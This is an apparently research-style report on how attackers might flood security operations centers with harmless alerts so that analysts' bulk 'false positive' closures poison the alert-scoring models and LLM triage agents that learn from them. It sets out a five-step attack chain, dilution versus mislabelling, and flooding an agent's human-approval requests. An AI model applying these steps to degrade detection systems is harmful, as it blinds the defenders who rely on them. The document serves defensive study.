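# Alert Flooding, Analyst Fatigue and Poisoned False-Positive Labels in Security AI

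## What is a false-positive disposition, and how could a flood of alerts corrupt it?

A security operations center, or SOC, is the team that watches an organization's computers, networks and accounts for signs of attack and responds to the attacks it finds. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), published by the American non-profit MITRE, describes it as the focal point for detecting, analyzing and responding to incidents. Much of its work starts with alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some recorded activity may be part of an attack. Most alerts turn out to have an innocent explanation, and analysts close them, very often with the label "false positive".

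Some security tools now also learn from that label, so new alerts that resemble old false positives sink to the bottom of the queue or close before anyone opens them. This gives attackers a reason to influence the label. An attacker might trigger so many harmless-looking alerts of one kind that worn-down analysts start closing all alerts of that kind in bulk. Tools trained on those closures might then discount the same kind of alert when it points to a real intrusion.

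### The life of one alert

An intruder in a Windows network may begin by listing the accounts in Active Directory, the central register of users and machines. A SOC can write a detection rule that fires when recorded activity contains such a listing, known as account enumeration. Domain controllers, the servers that hold copies of the register, can set off the same rule when they synchronize with one another. *Revisiting the Idea of the "False Positive"* (Slowik, 2022) uses this case to argue about terminology, but the case also shows what happens to an alert at each stage.

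When the rule fires, the detection tool writes a record. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the workflow at the security company Sophos, where the record holds the rule and detector that produced the alert, a title, a severity, the time, the underlying log events and the "entities" involved, such as an account or a machine. Software then puts records from different tools into one format, drops duplicates, groups alerts that seem to belong to the same attack and sorts what is left by priority into a queue.

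A tier-1 analyst takes the enumeration alert from the queue and triages it, deciding whether to close it or investigate further. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labor: tier 1 triages, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for threats that no alert has caught. Here the analyst sees that the request came from a domain controller during a routine synchronization, and closes the alert. An escalated alert gets a second look, but a closed one may get no further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out.

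Other people also affect the alert queue. Microsoft notes in its guidance on handling false positives that analysts often write exceptions that automatically close matching incidents, while SOC engineers typically change the detection rule itself. Many organizations also hire a managed provider, whose analysts handle alerts for many customers and know less about what is normal at each.

When analysts close an alert, they record its outcome, called the disposition. Microsoft's Sentinel security product requires this step and offers a comment field. Splunk, another large vendor, sets the disposition to "Undetermined" by default and lets administrators require analysts to choose one. Sophos labels an alert benign as soon as an analyst leaves it out of an investigation, and keeps the history of labels in the alert's record. The label can also be shared outside the SOC. *Reduce time to response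 with classification* (Saban, 2022) describes it as a way for Microsoft to learn about the quality of its detections.

Analysts can assign dispositions without looking at alerts one at a time. Microsoft's Defender XDR lets an analyst open a list of similar alerts and classify them all together in a few clicks. *Investigation Alert and Incident Selections*, from the managed provider Expel, lists a closing reason for alerts that the system closed automatically because too many had already attached to the same investigation. A stored disposition can therefore rest on a careful investigation, a glance at a list, or no human review at all.

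### Three outcomes and one overworked name

Most products offer some version of three dispositions. A true positive is an alert on activity that was malicious. A benign positive, or benign trigger, is an alert that fired correctly on activity with a legitimate explanation. The domain controller's alert was a benign positive. A false positive, strictly speaking, is an alert that should not have fired, because the rule's logic or its data was wrong. Expel gives the example of a login flagged as foreign even though the address was in Kentucky.

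A strict false positive is a defect in the rule, which should be repaired. After a benign positive, the rule should stay on, perhaps with a narrow exception, because an intruder's enumeration would trigger it in the same way. For Defender XDR, Microsoft advises generally ignoring such alerts but expecting them again when real attackers cause them.

Everyday usage doesn't distinguish the two. Slowik expects responders to mark the domain controller's alert as a false positive almost every time, and thinks they are wrong. The disagreement is about what an alert means. The domain controller's alert was correct if it meant only that enumeration took place, but false if it meant that an attack did. The second reading has official support. One definition in NIST's *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, is classifying benign activity as malicious. Microsoft's guidance is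 no stricter, listing normal activity by certain users and deliberate security scanning among the common causes of false positives. Turcotte and colleagues apply the term to whole categories of alert that tend not to lead to real incidents.

The labels analysts can choose when closing an alert also vary by product. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* include "benign true positive" and give a penetration test (an authorized mock attack) as the example. Palo Alto Networks' *Resolution reasons for incidents and alerts* (2024), which covers the company's Cortex XSIAM product, defines a false positive as an incident that is not a real threat.

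| Product | Rule right, activity malicious | Rule right, activity harmless | Rule or data wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sentinel | True positive | Benign positive | False positive |
| Microsoft Defender XDR | True positive | Informational, expected activity | False positive |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps | True positive | Benign true positive | False positive |
| Splunk Enterprise Security | True positive | Benign positive | False positive |
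| Expel | True positive | Benign | False positive |
| Palo Alto Networks Cortex XSIAM | True positive | False positive, with separate labels for security tests and known issues | False positive |

Some closures fit none of the three. Expel has a closure reason called "attack failed" for real attempts that compromised nothing, and another for cases without enough evidence to decide. An analyst whose menu lacks these options has to file a failed probe under another label.

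### Software that ranks alerts and software that investigates them

An alert-scoring model estimates the chance that each new alert matters, then ranks the queue by that estimate or closes the alerts that score lowest. Ndichu and colleagues describe a common method, which is to train a classifier on past alerts and the decisions analysts made on them. The classifier predicts the decision for a new alert from its type, severity, timing and source, and from how analysts treated earlier alerts. The AACT system at Sophos works this way, and can close an alert before it reaches the queue if its score for being malicious falls below a threshold. The other alerts go to analysts in order of score, and each decision updates the figures the model uses to score later alerts. Such a model predicts what analysts would decide, so if they mislabeled past alerts, it can learn their mistakes.

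A triage agent uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to investigate an alert roughly as a tier-1 analyst would. It searches the surrounding logs, uses the results to choose what to look up next, and proposes or records a disposition with its reasons in plain language. Microsoft's agent for Defender resolves the alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the malicious ones open for a person, while Splunk's only makes recommendations. Microsoft's agent learns only from feedback that a user explicitly applies, and so far only for email alerts. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) instead regenerates its agent's instructions from analysts' daily decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts.

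### Five links

Disposition poisoning means corrupting what a model learns from closed alerts by influencing which alerts analysts close and how they label them. If an attacker does this with a flood of alerts, five steps have to happen in order, and the attack fails if any one of them fails.

1. The attacker causes many alerts that look harmless. This fails if the attacker cannot set off the rule at will, if software merges the repeats into one alert, or if the burst itself gives the intruder away.
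2. Analysts tire and close the alerts in bulk. They might instead grow suspicious of a sudden surge, or trace it to one source and deal with that.
3. The SOC stores the closures as labels. A SOC that gives bulk and automatic closures their own code can keep them apart from considered judgements.
4. A model learns from the labels. Plenty of tools learn nothing from closures, or learn only from feedback that a person has approved.
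5. A real attack in the same category later gets a low rank or an automatic closure. The model may weigh other evidence heavily enough to keep the score up, or the same intrusion may set off different alerts that nobody has taught the model to discount.

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems, has separate entries for alert flooding and training-data poisoning. *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes attackers driving up the number of detections so that analysts waste time reviewing them. It also covers AI agents, which attackers can swamp with low-severity events or with actions that need a human's approval. Lost time is the only damage it lists. *Poison Training Data* describes attackers tampering with the data or labels that a model learns from, which they can do through a supplier or after gaining access to the system. Disposition poisoning would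 combine the two techniques without the attacker directly altering the training data, because the SOC's own staff write the labels as part of their normal work.

### Distraction, habit and learned scores

A flood of alerts can do damage even without a model involved. In the simplest case, analysts miss a real attack because it sits among hundreds of decoys. This is informational denial of service, in which decoys use up human attention the way an ordinary denial-of-service attack uses up a server's capacity. Nobody has learned anything false, and once the flood stops and the analysts clear the backlog, they can judge the next alert as well as before.

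An analyst who has closed four hundred harmless enumeration alerts may start closing them on sight, and the habit may last for weeks after the flood ends. The analyst can also turn the habit into a written rule. In Sentinel, an analyst can use any incident to create an exception that automatically closes similar ones. The exception expires after 24 hours by default, but the analyst can choose a later date. Alerts closed this way go unread because of the flood, even though no machine learning is involved.

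Once a model learns the habit from the analyst, it affects the whole category on every shift, regardless of who is tired or on duty. The habit could also spread to other organizations if a managed provider pools its customers' closures, as AACT does for some of its inputs. Because a low-scoring alert may close before it reaches the queue, analysts can lose the chance to notice the mistake, even though the detection rule keeps firing.

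Evidence for one of these harms is not evidence for the others. For example, a breach in which intruders hid behind noise is evidence that distraction works, but not about whether any model learned from the closures.

### Dilution and mislabelling

Ndichu and colleagues define the screening task formally and give every alert two labels, *y* for what it really was and *ŷ* for what the analyst recorded. Poisoning can happen even when the two labels match.

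Dilution is a form of disposition poisoning in which every label is correct. Suppose that analysts investigated 10 of the last 100 account-enumeration alerts, and that an attacker then triggers 900 harmless ones, which the analysts rightly close. The share that led to an investigation falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and a model that relies on this share will give the next enumeration alert a lower score, regardless of who triggered it.

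Mislabelling occurs when *y* and *ŷ* differ. For example, an analyst might close 300 enumeration alerts at once as benign when one of them came from an intruder mapping the network. The record would then pair a real attack with a benign label, and a model trained on it would learn to treat traces of that attack as signs of benign activity.

MITRE's entry on poisoned training data allows for both attacks that change the labels and attacks that do not. The two can occur together, when an intruder's early activity slips through among the decoys, but finding one is very different from finding the other. An attacker caused all 900 alerts, but each event did no damage, and an analyst looking at it alone would be right to close it. The alerts are hostile only as a set, so a reviewer who reopened closed alerts one by one could catch the mislabelled intruder but would still pass all 900.

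## Have attackers deliberately flooded defenders with noise?

Attackers have flooded defenders and their colleagues with noise many times, and the practice goes back well over a decade. In the published cases, they did it to distract people, hide a theft or set up a con. No case has surfaced in which an attacker flooded a SOC so that analysts' alert closures would mislead a model. The closest case involves Gmail's spam filter.

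Some of these cases are much better documented than others. A few rest on mail logs or a gang's leaked messages, while others rest on one anonymous official or the claims of a company with a product to sell. It also matters who received the noise, because a flood that hits a web server or a manager's inbox may never reach the people who close alerts.

### The false-alarm tools of 2001

By 2001, researchers had described most of the idea of flooding defenders with false alarms. An intrusion detection system (IDS) watches network traffic and raises an alarm when a packet, a small unit of that traffic, matches the stored pattern of a known attack. At the time, most of these systems judged each packet on its own because doing so was fast. A single packet that only looked like part of an attack therefore set off the same alarm as a real attack.

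Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, showed that an attacker could flood Snort, a free IDS, with alarms, and named the technique "squealing". Their test tool could trigger nearly every rule in Snort's files, producing several hundred alarms. They kept the tool private and reported the problem to the US government's infrastructure protection center and to CERT, which coordinates responses to software flaws. They tested only Snort, but thought many other products very likely shared the weakness.

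Patton and colleagues also listed ways an attacker might use false alarms. An attacker could bury a real attack under them, make an innocent machine look like the culprit, or set off so many that nobody trusted the IDS as evidence any more. In "target conditioning", the attacker repeats an activity until the security administrator has investigated it and flagged it as a false positive, then uses the same activity in a real attack. They pointed out that administrators often turned such patterns into filters, so the activity could still be ignored after everyone had forgotten the investigation. In "statistical poisoning", the attacker feeds bad data to a system that learns what normal traffic looks like.

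Conditioning and statistical poisoning together closely resemble disposition poisoning, in which the administrator's verdict is itself the bad data. Patton and colleagues treated the two ideas separately and tested neither. Their experiments showed that a tool could raise the alarms, but no administrators took part, so the effect on people was a prediction. The researchers also found it difficult to say whether attackers were already exploiting the weakness.

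Giovanni's *Fun with Packets* was more explicit about targeting people. Giovanni, who worked for the security company Endeavor Systems, had written a tool named Stick, which the paper presents as a denial-of-service attack on "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Giovanni reasoned that organizations hire just enough staff for a normal load of alarms, so a surge of false ones leaves nobody free to find the real one. Stick could raise more than 450 alarms within two seconds, and it also used up the sensor's processing capacity.

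Patton and colleagues were less worried about Stick than about quieter methods, because they expected competent administrators to recognize such an obvious flood. Their reasoning still applies to any attack that depends on volume.

Giovanni's paper also gives an early account of how repeated events could mislead detection software. Some systems scored events by how unusual they were, so an event that kept recurring would drop in priority, and a real attack could then be less likely to be detected. Giovanni cited an older system from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose operators learned to distrust its scores once an intrusion had begun, because an attack that went on long enough came to count as normal. Giovanni guessed that fake attacks would have had the same effect. This is an anecdote without data, and the system learned from the events themselves, not from analysts' labels.

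Neither paper names an organization that suffered such an attack, and the people behind Stick tried to prevent one. In March 2001, Giovanni described a plan on the Security Incidents mailing list, in the thread *Statefull inspection on IDS*, to hold the tool back for a month or two while vendors adapted their products. When a press report that month referred to malicious coders, the moderator of another mailing list, Information Security News, objected that the coders had shared Stick only with IDS vendors.

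Snort's developers fixed much of the problem that same year by making Snort check whether a packet belonged to a real connection. According to a 2004 post on the IDS mailing list, Snort's inspection of TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic, had been immune for three years to Stick, to a similar tool named Snot and to their successors. The fix works against forged packets, but not against an intruder who is already inside a network and sets off alerts with real but harmless activity, such as the account enumeration in the earlier example.

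### Denial-of-service attacks as a smokescreen

Criminals were using noise as cover by late 2011, when they began to pair bank fraud with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many hijacked computers send junk traffic to a website until it fails. The law firm Alston & Bird (2013) described attacks meant to distract bank staff while criminals stole login details and wired money out. The criminals used a kit that sold on underground forums for $200.

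The best-described case is a theft from Ascent Builders, a construction firm in Sacramento. Around midday on December 24, 2012, thieves began moving money out of the firm's accounts at Bank of the West, and soon afterwards a DDoS attack knocked the bank's website offline. KrebsOnSecurity (2013), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported that the thieves took more than $900,000 and moved it through 62 "money mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on. When the firm's controller tried to check the accounts earlier that day, the thieves' malware on her computer blocked the bank's page and displayed a notice that the bank was offline for 24 hours.

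The president of Ascent Builders spoke on the record about the theft. The evidence for the DDoS attack is weaker: a law enforcement source confirmed it on condition of anonymity, the FBI declined to comment and the bank did not reply. Nobody from the bank described what its staff were doing during the attack. The timing is fairly well established, but the claim that the attack distracted anyone is inferred from that timing.

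Other reports make the inference more plausible. CRN's *DDoS Attacks Behind Unauthorized Wire Transfers, ACH Fraud* reports that researchers at Dell SecureWorks, a security company that worked with several affected banks, found a repeated sequence. The attackers ran a short test to see whether they could bring the bank's site down. If it worked, they attacked again soon afterwards, just after an unauthorized transfer. Bank of the West recovered about half of Ascent's money, which suggests what the thieves stood to gain from even a short delay. The sequence also meant that SecureWorks could warn banks that a brief DDoS attack might be a sign of a fraudulent transfer.

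Later examples come from weaker sources, two company blogs that repeat other people's reporting. Nokia's *DDoS attacks* describes a breach at the Russian betting company 1win in late 2024, in which a hacker copied 96 million user records, reportedly using waves of DDoS traffic as cover. Digital Guardian's *DDoS As a Cover for Data Theft* cites a press account of the same tactic being used against Sony, and mentions that the FFIEC, a council of US banking regulators, warned banks about it in 2014.

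Even the solid cases provide little evidence about closed alerts. A DDoS attack is a real attack, so an analyst who labels it correctly will mark it a true positive. The flood takes up analysts' time, but it doesn't create a large set of alerts marked harmless for a model to learn from.

### Floods aimed at employees

Email bombing is better documented and closer in structure to alert flooding. An attacker signs the victim's address up for thousands of newsletters and online accounts, and the companies behind them unknowingly send the flood. *Subscription Bombing* (Payer and Wüest, 2026) studied 24 waves of these attacks, totaling 46,970 emails, against medium-sized and large European organizations between October and December 2024. The average wave delivered 1,957 emails. The largest delivered 4,847 in under two hours to an account that would normally receive fewer than ten an hour.

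The attackers chose their targets and timing carefully. Most victims were directors or more senior managers whose addresses were public or easy to guess. Half of the attacks took place on a Friday, 80 percent began in the morning, and none occurred between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Payer and Wüest think the attackers worked office hours because they often needed to talk to the victim.

In many cases the flood was a pretext for a phone call. Someone posing as the company's IT help desk would call the overwhelmed employee, offer to fix the problem and ask for remote access. Payer and Wüest cite incidents that the security company Rapid7 reported in 2024, in which the ransomware group Black Basta did this. They also quote a message from the group's chat logs, which leaked in February 2025: "I will flood their inboxes with spam, and you will call them". No other case of deliberate noise has such direct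 evidence of the attackers' purpose.

MITRE has since added the tactic to ATT&CK, its catalog of techniques for attacking ordinary computer systems. MITRE's *Email Bombing* (2025) cites Storm-1811, a criminal group that sent victims large volumes of harmless spam and then posed as IT support. MITRE's profile of the group links it to Black Basta ransomware.

The other main use of email flooding is concealment. MITRE notes that a flood of email can bury security alerts and help desk tickets. Payer and Wüest describe a person who, in 2024, found an order confirmation buried in unwanted mail. A fraudster had just bought an iPhone with the victim's card. Their own data contains no clear example of this. The two attacks they examined most closely, against senior managers at one international company, included 126 password-reset emails. These might have been cover for an account takeover, but most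 came from lifestyle and food websites, and many were for accounts that the attacker had just created. Payer and Wüest suspect that the attacker planned to follow up with a fake support call, and that the plan failed.

Wüest works for xorlab, the email security company that supplied the data, and all the victims were its customers, so the study is poor evidence of how common these attacks are, though it is good evidence of how they work. The journalist Alger (2025) reported a similar case from another vendor, Darktrace, in *New research identifies, analyzes an email bombing attack*. In February 2025, one user received more than 150 emails from 107 domains in under five minutes, and the email gateway stopped none of them.

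Filters do badly against this kind of flood because each email looks harmless on its own, just as each of the 900 enumeration alerts would to a reviewer. Over 70 percent of the emails in Payer and Wüest's data were scored as not spam, which was fair for each email taken alone, since real companies had sent them from legitimate servers. Such a flood could also reach the SOC's records if employees reported the messages as suspicious and analysts closed hundreds of reports as harmless, though neither Payer and Wüest nor MITRE describes that happening.

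Attackers also wear employees down with repeated login prompts. Many organizations ask staff to approve each login with a tap on a phone. An attacker who already has the password can trigger one request after another, hoping the user will approve one out of annoyance or confusion. Security teams call this push fatigue or MFA (multi-factor authentication) fatigue. Uber reported that in its September 2022 breach, a contractor received repeated requests and eventually accepted one.

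In such a case the noise is the means of getting in, not a cover for something else, and it works because repetition changes a person's answer to the same question. An alert flood would have to affect an analyst in the same way. But the contractor had one decision to make and no training in judging it, while an analyst has logs to check and colleagues to ask. A single wrong closure also doesn't by itself let anyone into the network.

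### Noise aimed at analysts

Public reports of attackers who exploited the habits of security analysts are much rarer. The clearest comes from Microsoft, which tracked a state-backed espionage group under the name BISMUTH. In July and August 2020 the group broke into companies and government institutions in France and Vietnam and installed coin miners, programs that use a victim's computers to generate cryptocurrency. Coin miners are common and seldom urgent, so their alerts tend to get low priority. After installing them, the group began stealing passwords.

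Microsoft treated the miners as both a distraction and a way to earn money from the break-ins. Distraction seems the more likely main motive, because the miners earned little more than $1,000 in total, a trivial amount for a group that had been spying on multinational corporations and governments since at least 2012. But Microsoft inferred the motive from the group's behavior and had no leaked messages to confirm it.

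BISMUTH exploited the low priority that analysts already gave coin miners, so it did not need a flood. This takes an attacker less effort than disposition poisoning, because analysts have already learned from years of ordinary closures which alerts to leave for later. It also gives defenders a reason to look again at any category they have learned to ignore, whether or not anyone has tried to manipulate it.

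A March article in The Hacker News (2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker floods a SOC by sending a large organization thousands of crude phishing emails. Employees report them, the queue grows and analysts spend less time on each report. The attacker also sends a few carefully written messages to people with access to critical systems, made to resemble the vendor emails and document notifications that analysts have learned to approve quickly. According to the article, an investigation that should take minutes is delayed by 3 to 12 hours.

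The mechanism is believable, but the evidence for it is thin. The article states that red-team exercises (authorized mock attacks) and incident reports have documented attackers timing mass phishing to coincide with targeted messages, but it names no exercise, report, victim or attacker. It also says that 66 percent of security teams cannot keep up with their alerts, without naming the research. The piece came from a commercial partner of the site and ends by promoting Conifers.ai, claiming that the company's AI product would absorb such a flood.

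No named case of attackers deliberately flooding defenders with noise has surfaced. Black Basta flooded employees rather than defenders, and then telephoned them. BISMUTH sent tailored emails to only one person at each organization, so there was no mass mailing to hide behind. The formal work on the subject isn't based on an incident either. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) defines informational denial of service mathematically and tests a defense against it in simulation.

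The absence of this attack from the public record is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because it would be hard to recognize. Large organizations constantly receive crude phishing, so an analyst who finds one well-made message among a thousand crude ones cannot tell from that alone whether the same people sent both kinds. To show that a flood was deliberate, investigators would need further evidence, such as shared infrastructure behind both kinds of message or a leaked plan like Black Basta's. Few victims publish enough about their alert queues for outsiders to check.

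MITRE's assessment is also cautious. Its *ATLAS* catalog (2020) has listed flooding AI systems with chaff as technique AML.T0046 since May 2021, with the maturity label "Feasible". Many other techniques are labeled "Demonstrated", and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a language model reads, is labeled "Realized". In plain English, "feasible" is the weakest of the three words, and it fits a technique that people have good reason to expect but have seldom or never caught anyone using.

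MITRE later added the part of the entry on AI agents. A person who has to approve an agent's actions is in much the same position as the employee with the login prompts. If a triage agent asks permission before it closes alerts, an attacker who can cause alerts can also cause approval requests, so the same problem could arise. MITRE cites no incident for either part of the entry.

### Noise meant to train a model

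Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defenses against abuse, described how advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam". They were trying to shift the boundary that Gmail's classifier had learned between good mail and bad, so that more spam would get through. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein called this "model skewing" and ranked it as the most common kind of data poisoning that Google saw.

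This first-hand account from the company under attack shows that criminals will try to corrupt a security model's labels, at least when the target is as valuable as Gmail. Bursztein did not report how many false labels the spammers submitted or whether the filter's accuracy suffered. He described only attempts, and Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so a shift in one component might not have let much spam through.

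The Gmail case is an example of mislabelling, because the messages really were spam, so there is still no real incident of dilution. Gmail also lets its users label messages, so the spammers could supply false labels themselves, but nobody outside a SOC can label its alerts.

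## What does a flood of alerts do to analysts' judgement?

An attacker who cannot label a SOC's alerts directly has to influence the analysts who label them. Overloaded analysts might leave alerts unopened, or they might open them and decide badly. The difference matters for disposition poisoning because an unopened alert may never get a disposition, while a carelessly closed one gets a disposition that a model can learn from.

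Ndichu and colleagues treat the two failures separately in their formal account of alert fatigue. They track the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision (the uninvestigated rate) and the share of harmless alerts that analysts mark as malicious. They also track the loss of decision quality over a shift, ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is analysts' accuracy after working for time t. A SOC has alert fatigue when one or more of these measures exceeds the level it can tolerate. Surveys provide plenty of figures for unread alerts, but for ΔQ, which bears most directly on poisoned labels, Ndichu and colleagues can cite only analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports.

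### What analysts say

The best-known collection of those impressions is *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). The Oxford researchers surveyed 20 practitioners online and used the answers to plan interviews with 21 people at seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Five of the SOCs were managed providers and two served their own organizations. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers sorted the transcripts by theme until new interviews added no new themes.

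In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not. The 99 percent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for one provider. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that these alerts were mostly benign triggers rather than tool errors, but the analyst added that "we still have to look at them".

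One provider had a customer who sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The provider could not switch the rule off because it needed the same rule to catch a real attack. An analyst on that account sees the alarm repeatedly and is right to dismiss it each time. A flood of harmless alerts would look the same to the analyst.

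Several interviewees described losing trust in particular sources of alerts. An incident responder had no "high respect" for tools that raise an alarm without giving the reason, but respected alarms that combined evidence from several systems. A lead analyst said that vague descriptions leave people unable to confirm whether anything bad happened, and Alahmadi and colleagues report that such alerts often lead to no action. Another analyst said that nobody has time to review all the results from a rule that fires constantly. Analysts therefore seem to lose trust in individual rules or tools. If so, an attacker could discredit one category of alert without exhausting analysts in general.

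The interviews also suggest that a flood of alerts does not always make analysts careless. One team noticed a huge amount of ICMP traffic, the messages that computers use to test network connections, and investigated until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. At managed providers, analysts worried about fines or about looking incompetent, and an engineer said that most were afraid not to pass alarms on to the customer. Such analysts escalate too much. The customer then has to read the alarms, and may tire and reply that they are all known and harmless.

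Not everyone agrees that false positives are a serious burden. Interviews by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider them a significant problem, which is partly why Alahmadi and colleagues did their study. The distinction between benign triggers and false alarms may explain some of the disagreement, since an analyst can think a tool works properly and still find its output tedious.

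All these findings are self-reported by a small group that senior managers helped recruit. Nobody checked how the interviewees had closed alerts, so the study cannot show whether those who distrusted an alert also misjudged it. Ndichu and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that analysts adopt blanket suppression rules and skim by severity. The study does not report blanket suppression, and its closest finding to skimming is that 47 percent of survey respondents said they processed alerts by severity rating.

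### What analysts do

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues observed five junior analysts at a commercial SOC, each with about three months' experience, who thought aloud while investigating alerts from its live environment. Real attacks there are rare, so the researchers replayed the network traffic of ten attacks into the sensors. This produced 22 attack alerts, which they mixed with 178 ordinary ones. Two analysts investigated each alert separately, for 400 investigations in all.

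The analysts looked at related alerts, meaning earlier instances of the same alert or others from around the same time, in only 48 percent of investigations. In 22 percent they relied on memory, remarking for example that a certain password-guessing alert "happens quite often". Only one analyst ran a search to see how often an alert had fired before. When an alert was familiar, analysts tended to skip checking why the rule had fired, and some went straight for the detail that would let them dismiss it. One began investigating a scan alert by asking whether the target had replied, hoping for a failed connection.

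So after three months these analysts already dismissed some alerts out of habit, without any attacker encouraging them to. The shortcuts were often sound, since a failed connection usually does mean that a scan achieved nothing. But Kersten's group had earlier found that the odds of classifying an alert correctly rose by 167 percent when analysts followed a set order that covered the rule, related alerts, the machine involved and evidence of an attack, so skipping steps probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

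Analysts in the study still investigated attack alerts more thoroughly than the others. They took a median of eight steps on attack alerts, twice as many as on the rest, and checked why the rule had fired in 80 percent of attack-alert investigations, against 49 percent of the others. The study cannot show the effect of a flood, because Kersten and colleagues did not vary the number of alerts. Attacks also made up 11 percent of the alerts, a far higher share than analysts see in normal work.

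### Counting the alerts nobody reads

Independent measurements of alert volume are scarce. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded alerts from a single open-source detection tool at one company for a week. Six rules raised 15,060 alerts, some of them from an attack the researchers simulated. That is an average of about 90 an hour, day and night. The company also ran several other detection tools, and the researchers thought this tool's alerts alone might exceed what the analysts could review.

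Most of the other current figures come from companies that sell products to address the problem. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) summarizes a survey of 250 IT and security professionals commissioned by Prophet Security, whose products use AI to investigate alerts. Respondents said that their organizations leave 28 percent of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60 percent said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a material incident. Forty percent had disabled detection rules for lack of staff or had considered it. The survey combines those two answers, so it doesn't show how many disabled rules.

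Respondents to the survey also estimated that the average investigation takes about 75 minutes, and more than a quarter of organizations reported over 500 alerts a day. If an organization with 500 alerts investigated 72 percent of them at that pace, the work would fill 56 eight-hour shifts every day. Few SOCs have close to that many analysts. Respondents probably counted a quick dismissal as handling an alert but had longer cases in mind when they estimated the time.

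Other vendors' figures differ widely. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* gives an average of 2,992 alerts a day, with 63 percent unaddressed, more than twice Prophet's share. Vectra's *Alert fatigue explained* cites a 2025 finding by the training organization SANS that 73 percent of security teams name false positives as their top detection challenge. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) reports a survey by the vendor Filigran of 168 people at a London-area trade show, in which only 26 percent chose false positives and low-priority alerts as the biggest waste of their time. These surveys asked different people different questions, so their results do not strictly contradict each other and cannot be combined into an estimate.

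In *Anton's Alert Fatigue* (November 2024), Anton Chuvakin, who works on security at Google Cloud, used an AI agent to collect popular statistics on alert fatigue and judged many of them "befuddling, conflicting and useless". According to one, SOC teams face an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignore 62 percent. According to another, analysts can't deal with 67 percent of alerts, and 83 percent are false positives. According to a third, 56 percent of companies with more than 10,000 employees receive at least 1,000 alerts a day. That leaves 44 percent of the largest companies below 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 3,832. Chuvakin told readers that the list mixed good figures with bad ones, without identifying which were which. The only pattern in the list was that teams feel overwhelmed and many of their alerts are false.

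Academic papers also cite figures like these. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed review, opens with a claim by the company JupiterOne that the number of computing assets in business use grew 133 percent in 2023. Ndichu and colleagues rely on industry reports to describe the size of the burden, and note that of the 87 studies they analyzed most closely, few tested anything in a working SOC.

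The main academic review, *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* by Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri, Nepal and Paris (*ACM Computing Surveys*, April 2025), traces fatigue to four groups of causes and discusses how far software should replace analysts, assist them or work alongside them. The review is useful on ordinary overload, but when Ndichu and colleagues compared it with similar reviews, they marked it as not covering adversarial robustness, meaning how well tools withstand deliberate manipulation. The literature on fatigue has mostly treated the alerts as an accidental result of bad rules and busy networks.

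Employees' use of AI tools may be making this accidental problem worse. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), an article based on a security company's own data, reports that alerts set off by these tools rose 685 percent between February and June 2026, though they were still only 0.43 percent of the 16.9 million alerts the company reviewed. Coding agents open command shells, read stored passwords and download packages for legitimate work, and detection tools often cannot distinguish this from the early stages of an intrusion. The company classified nearly all of these alerts as noise, so analysts may learn to dismiss a category of alerts that real intruders also set off.

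### Alerts moved out of sight

The ransomware attack on Suffolk County, New York, shows what can happen when a team stops looking at its alerts. The intruders first entered the network in December 2021, and the county took its systems offline on September 8, 2022. In its 2024 report, a special committee of the county legislature found that the IT staff had been receiving hundreds of alerts a day in the weeks before the attack and had redirected them to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat program.

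The official inquiry into Suffolk is better evidence than any vendor survey because it had access to the people involved and traced what became of the warnings. Suffolk's staff reacted to the volume of alerts by changing where they were sent, which let real warnings go unheeded regardless of how any analyst would have judged them. Redirecting an alert doesn't classify it, so the redirection alone would have given no labels to a model that learns from how analysts close alerts. The committee also did not describe a deliberate flood.

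Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Months earlier, the company had bought a malware detection tool for $1.6 million. The tool detected the intruders' malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had turned off the tool's automatic deletion feature, and Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been skeptical of the tool. That is a guess, and a team can ignore an escalation for many reasons.

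### Why people miss what they rarely see

People who search for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, even if they are rested and trying hard. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it is a reason besides fatigue to expect more mistakes during a flood.

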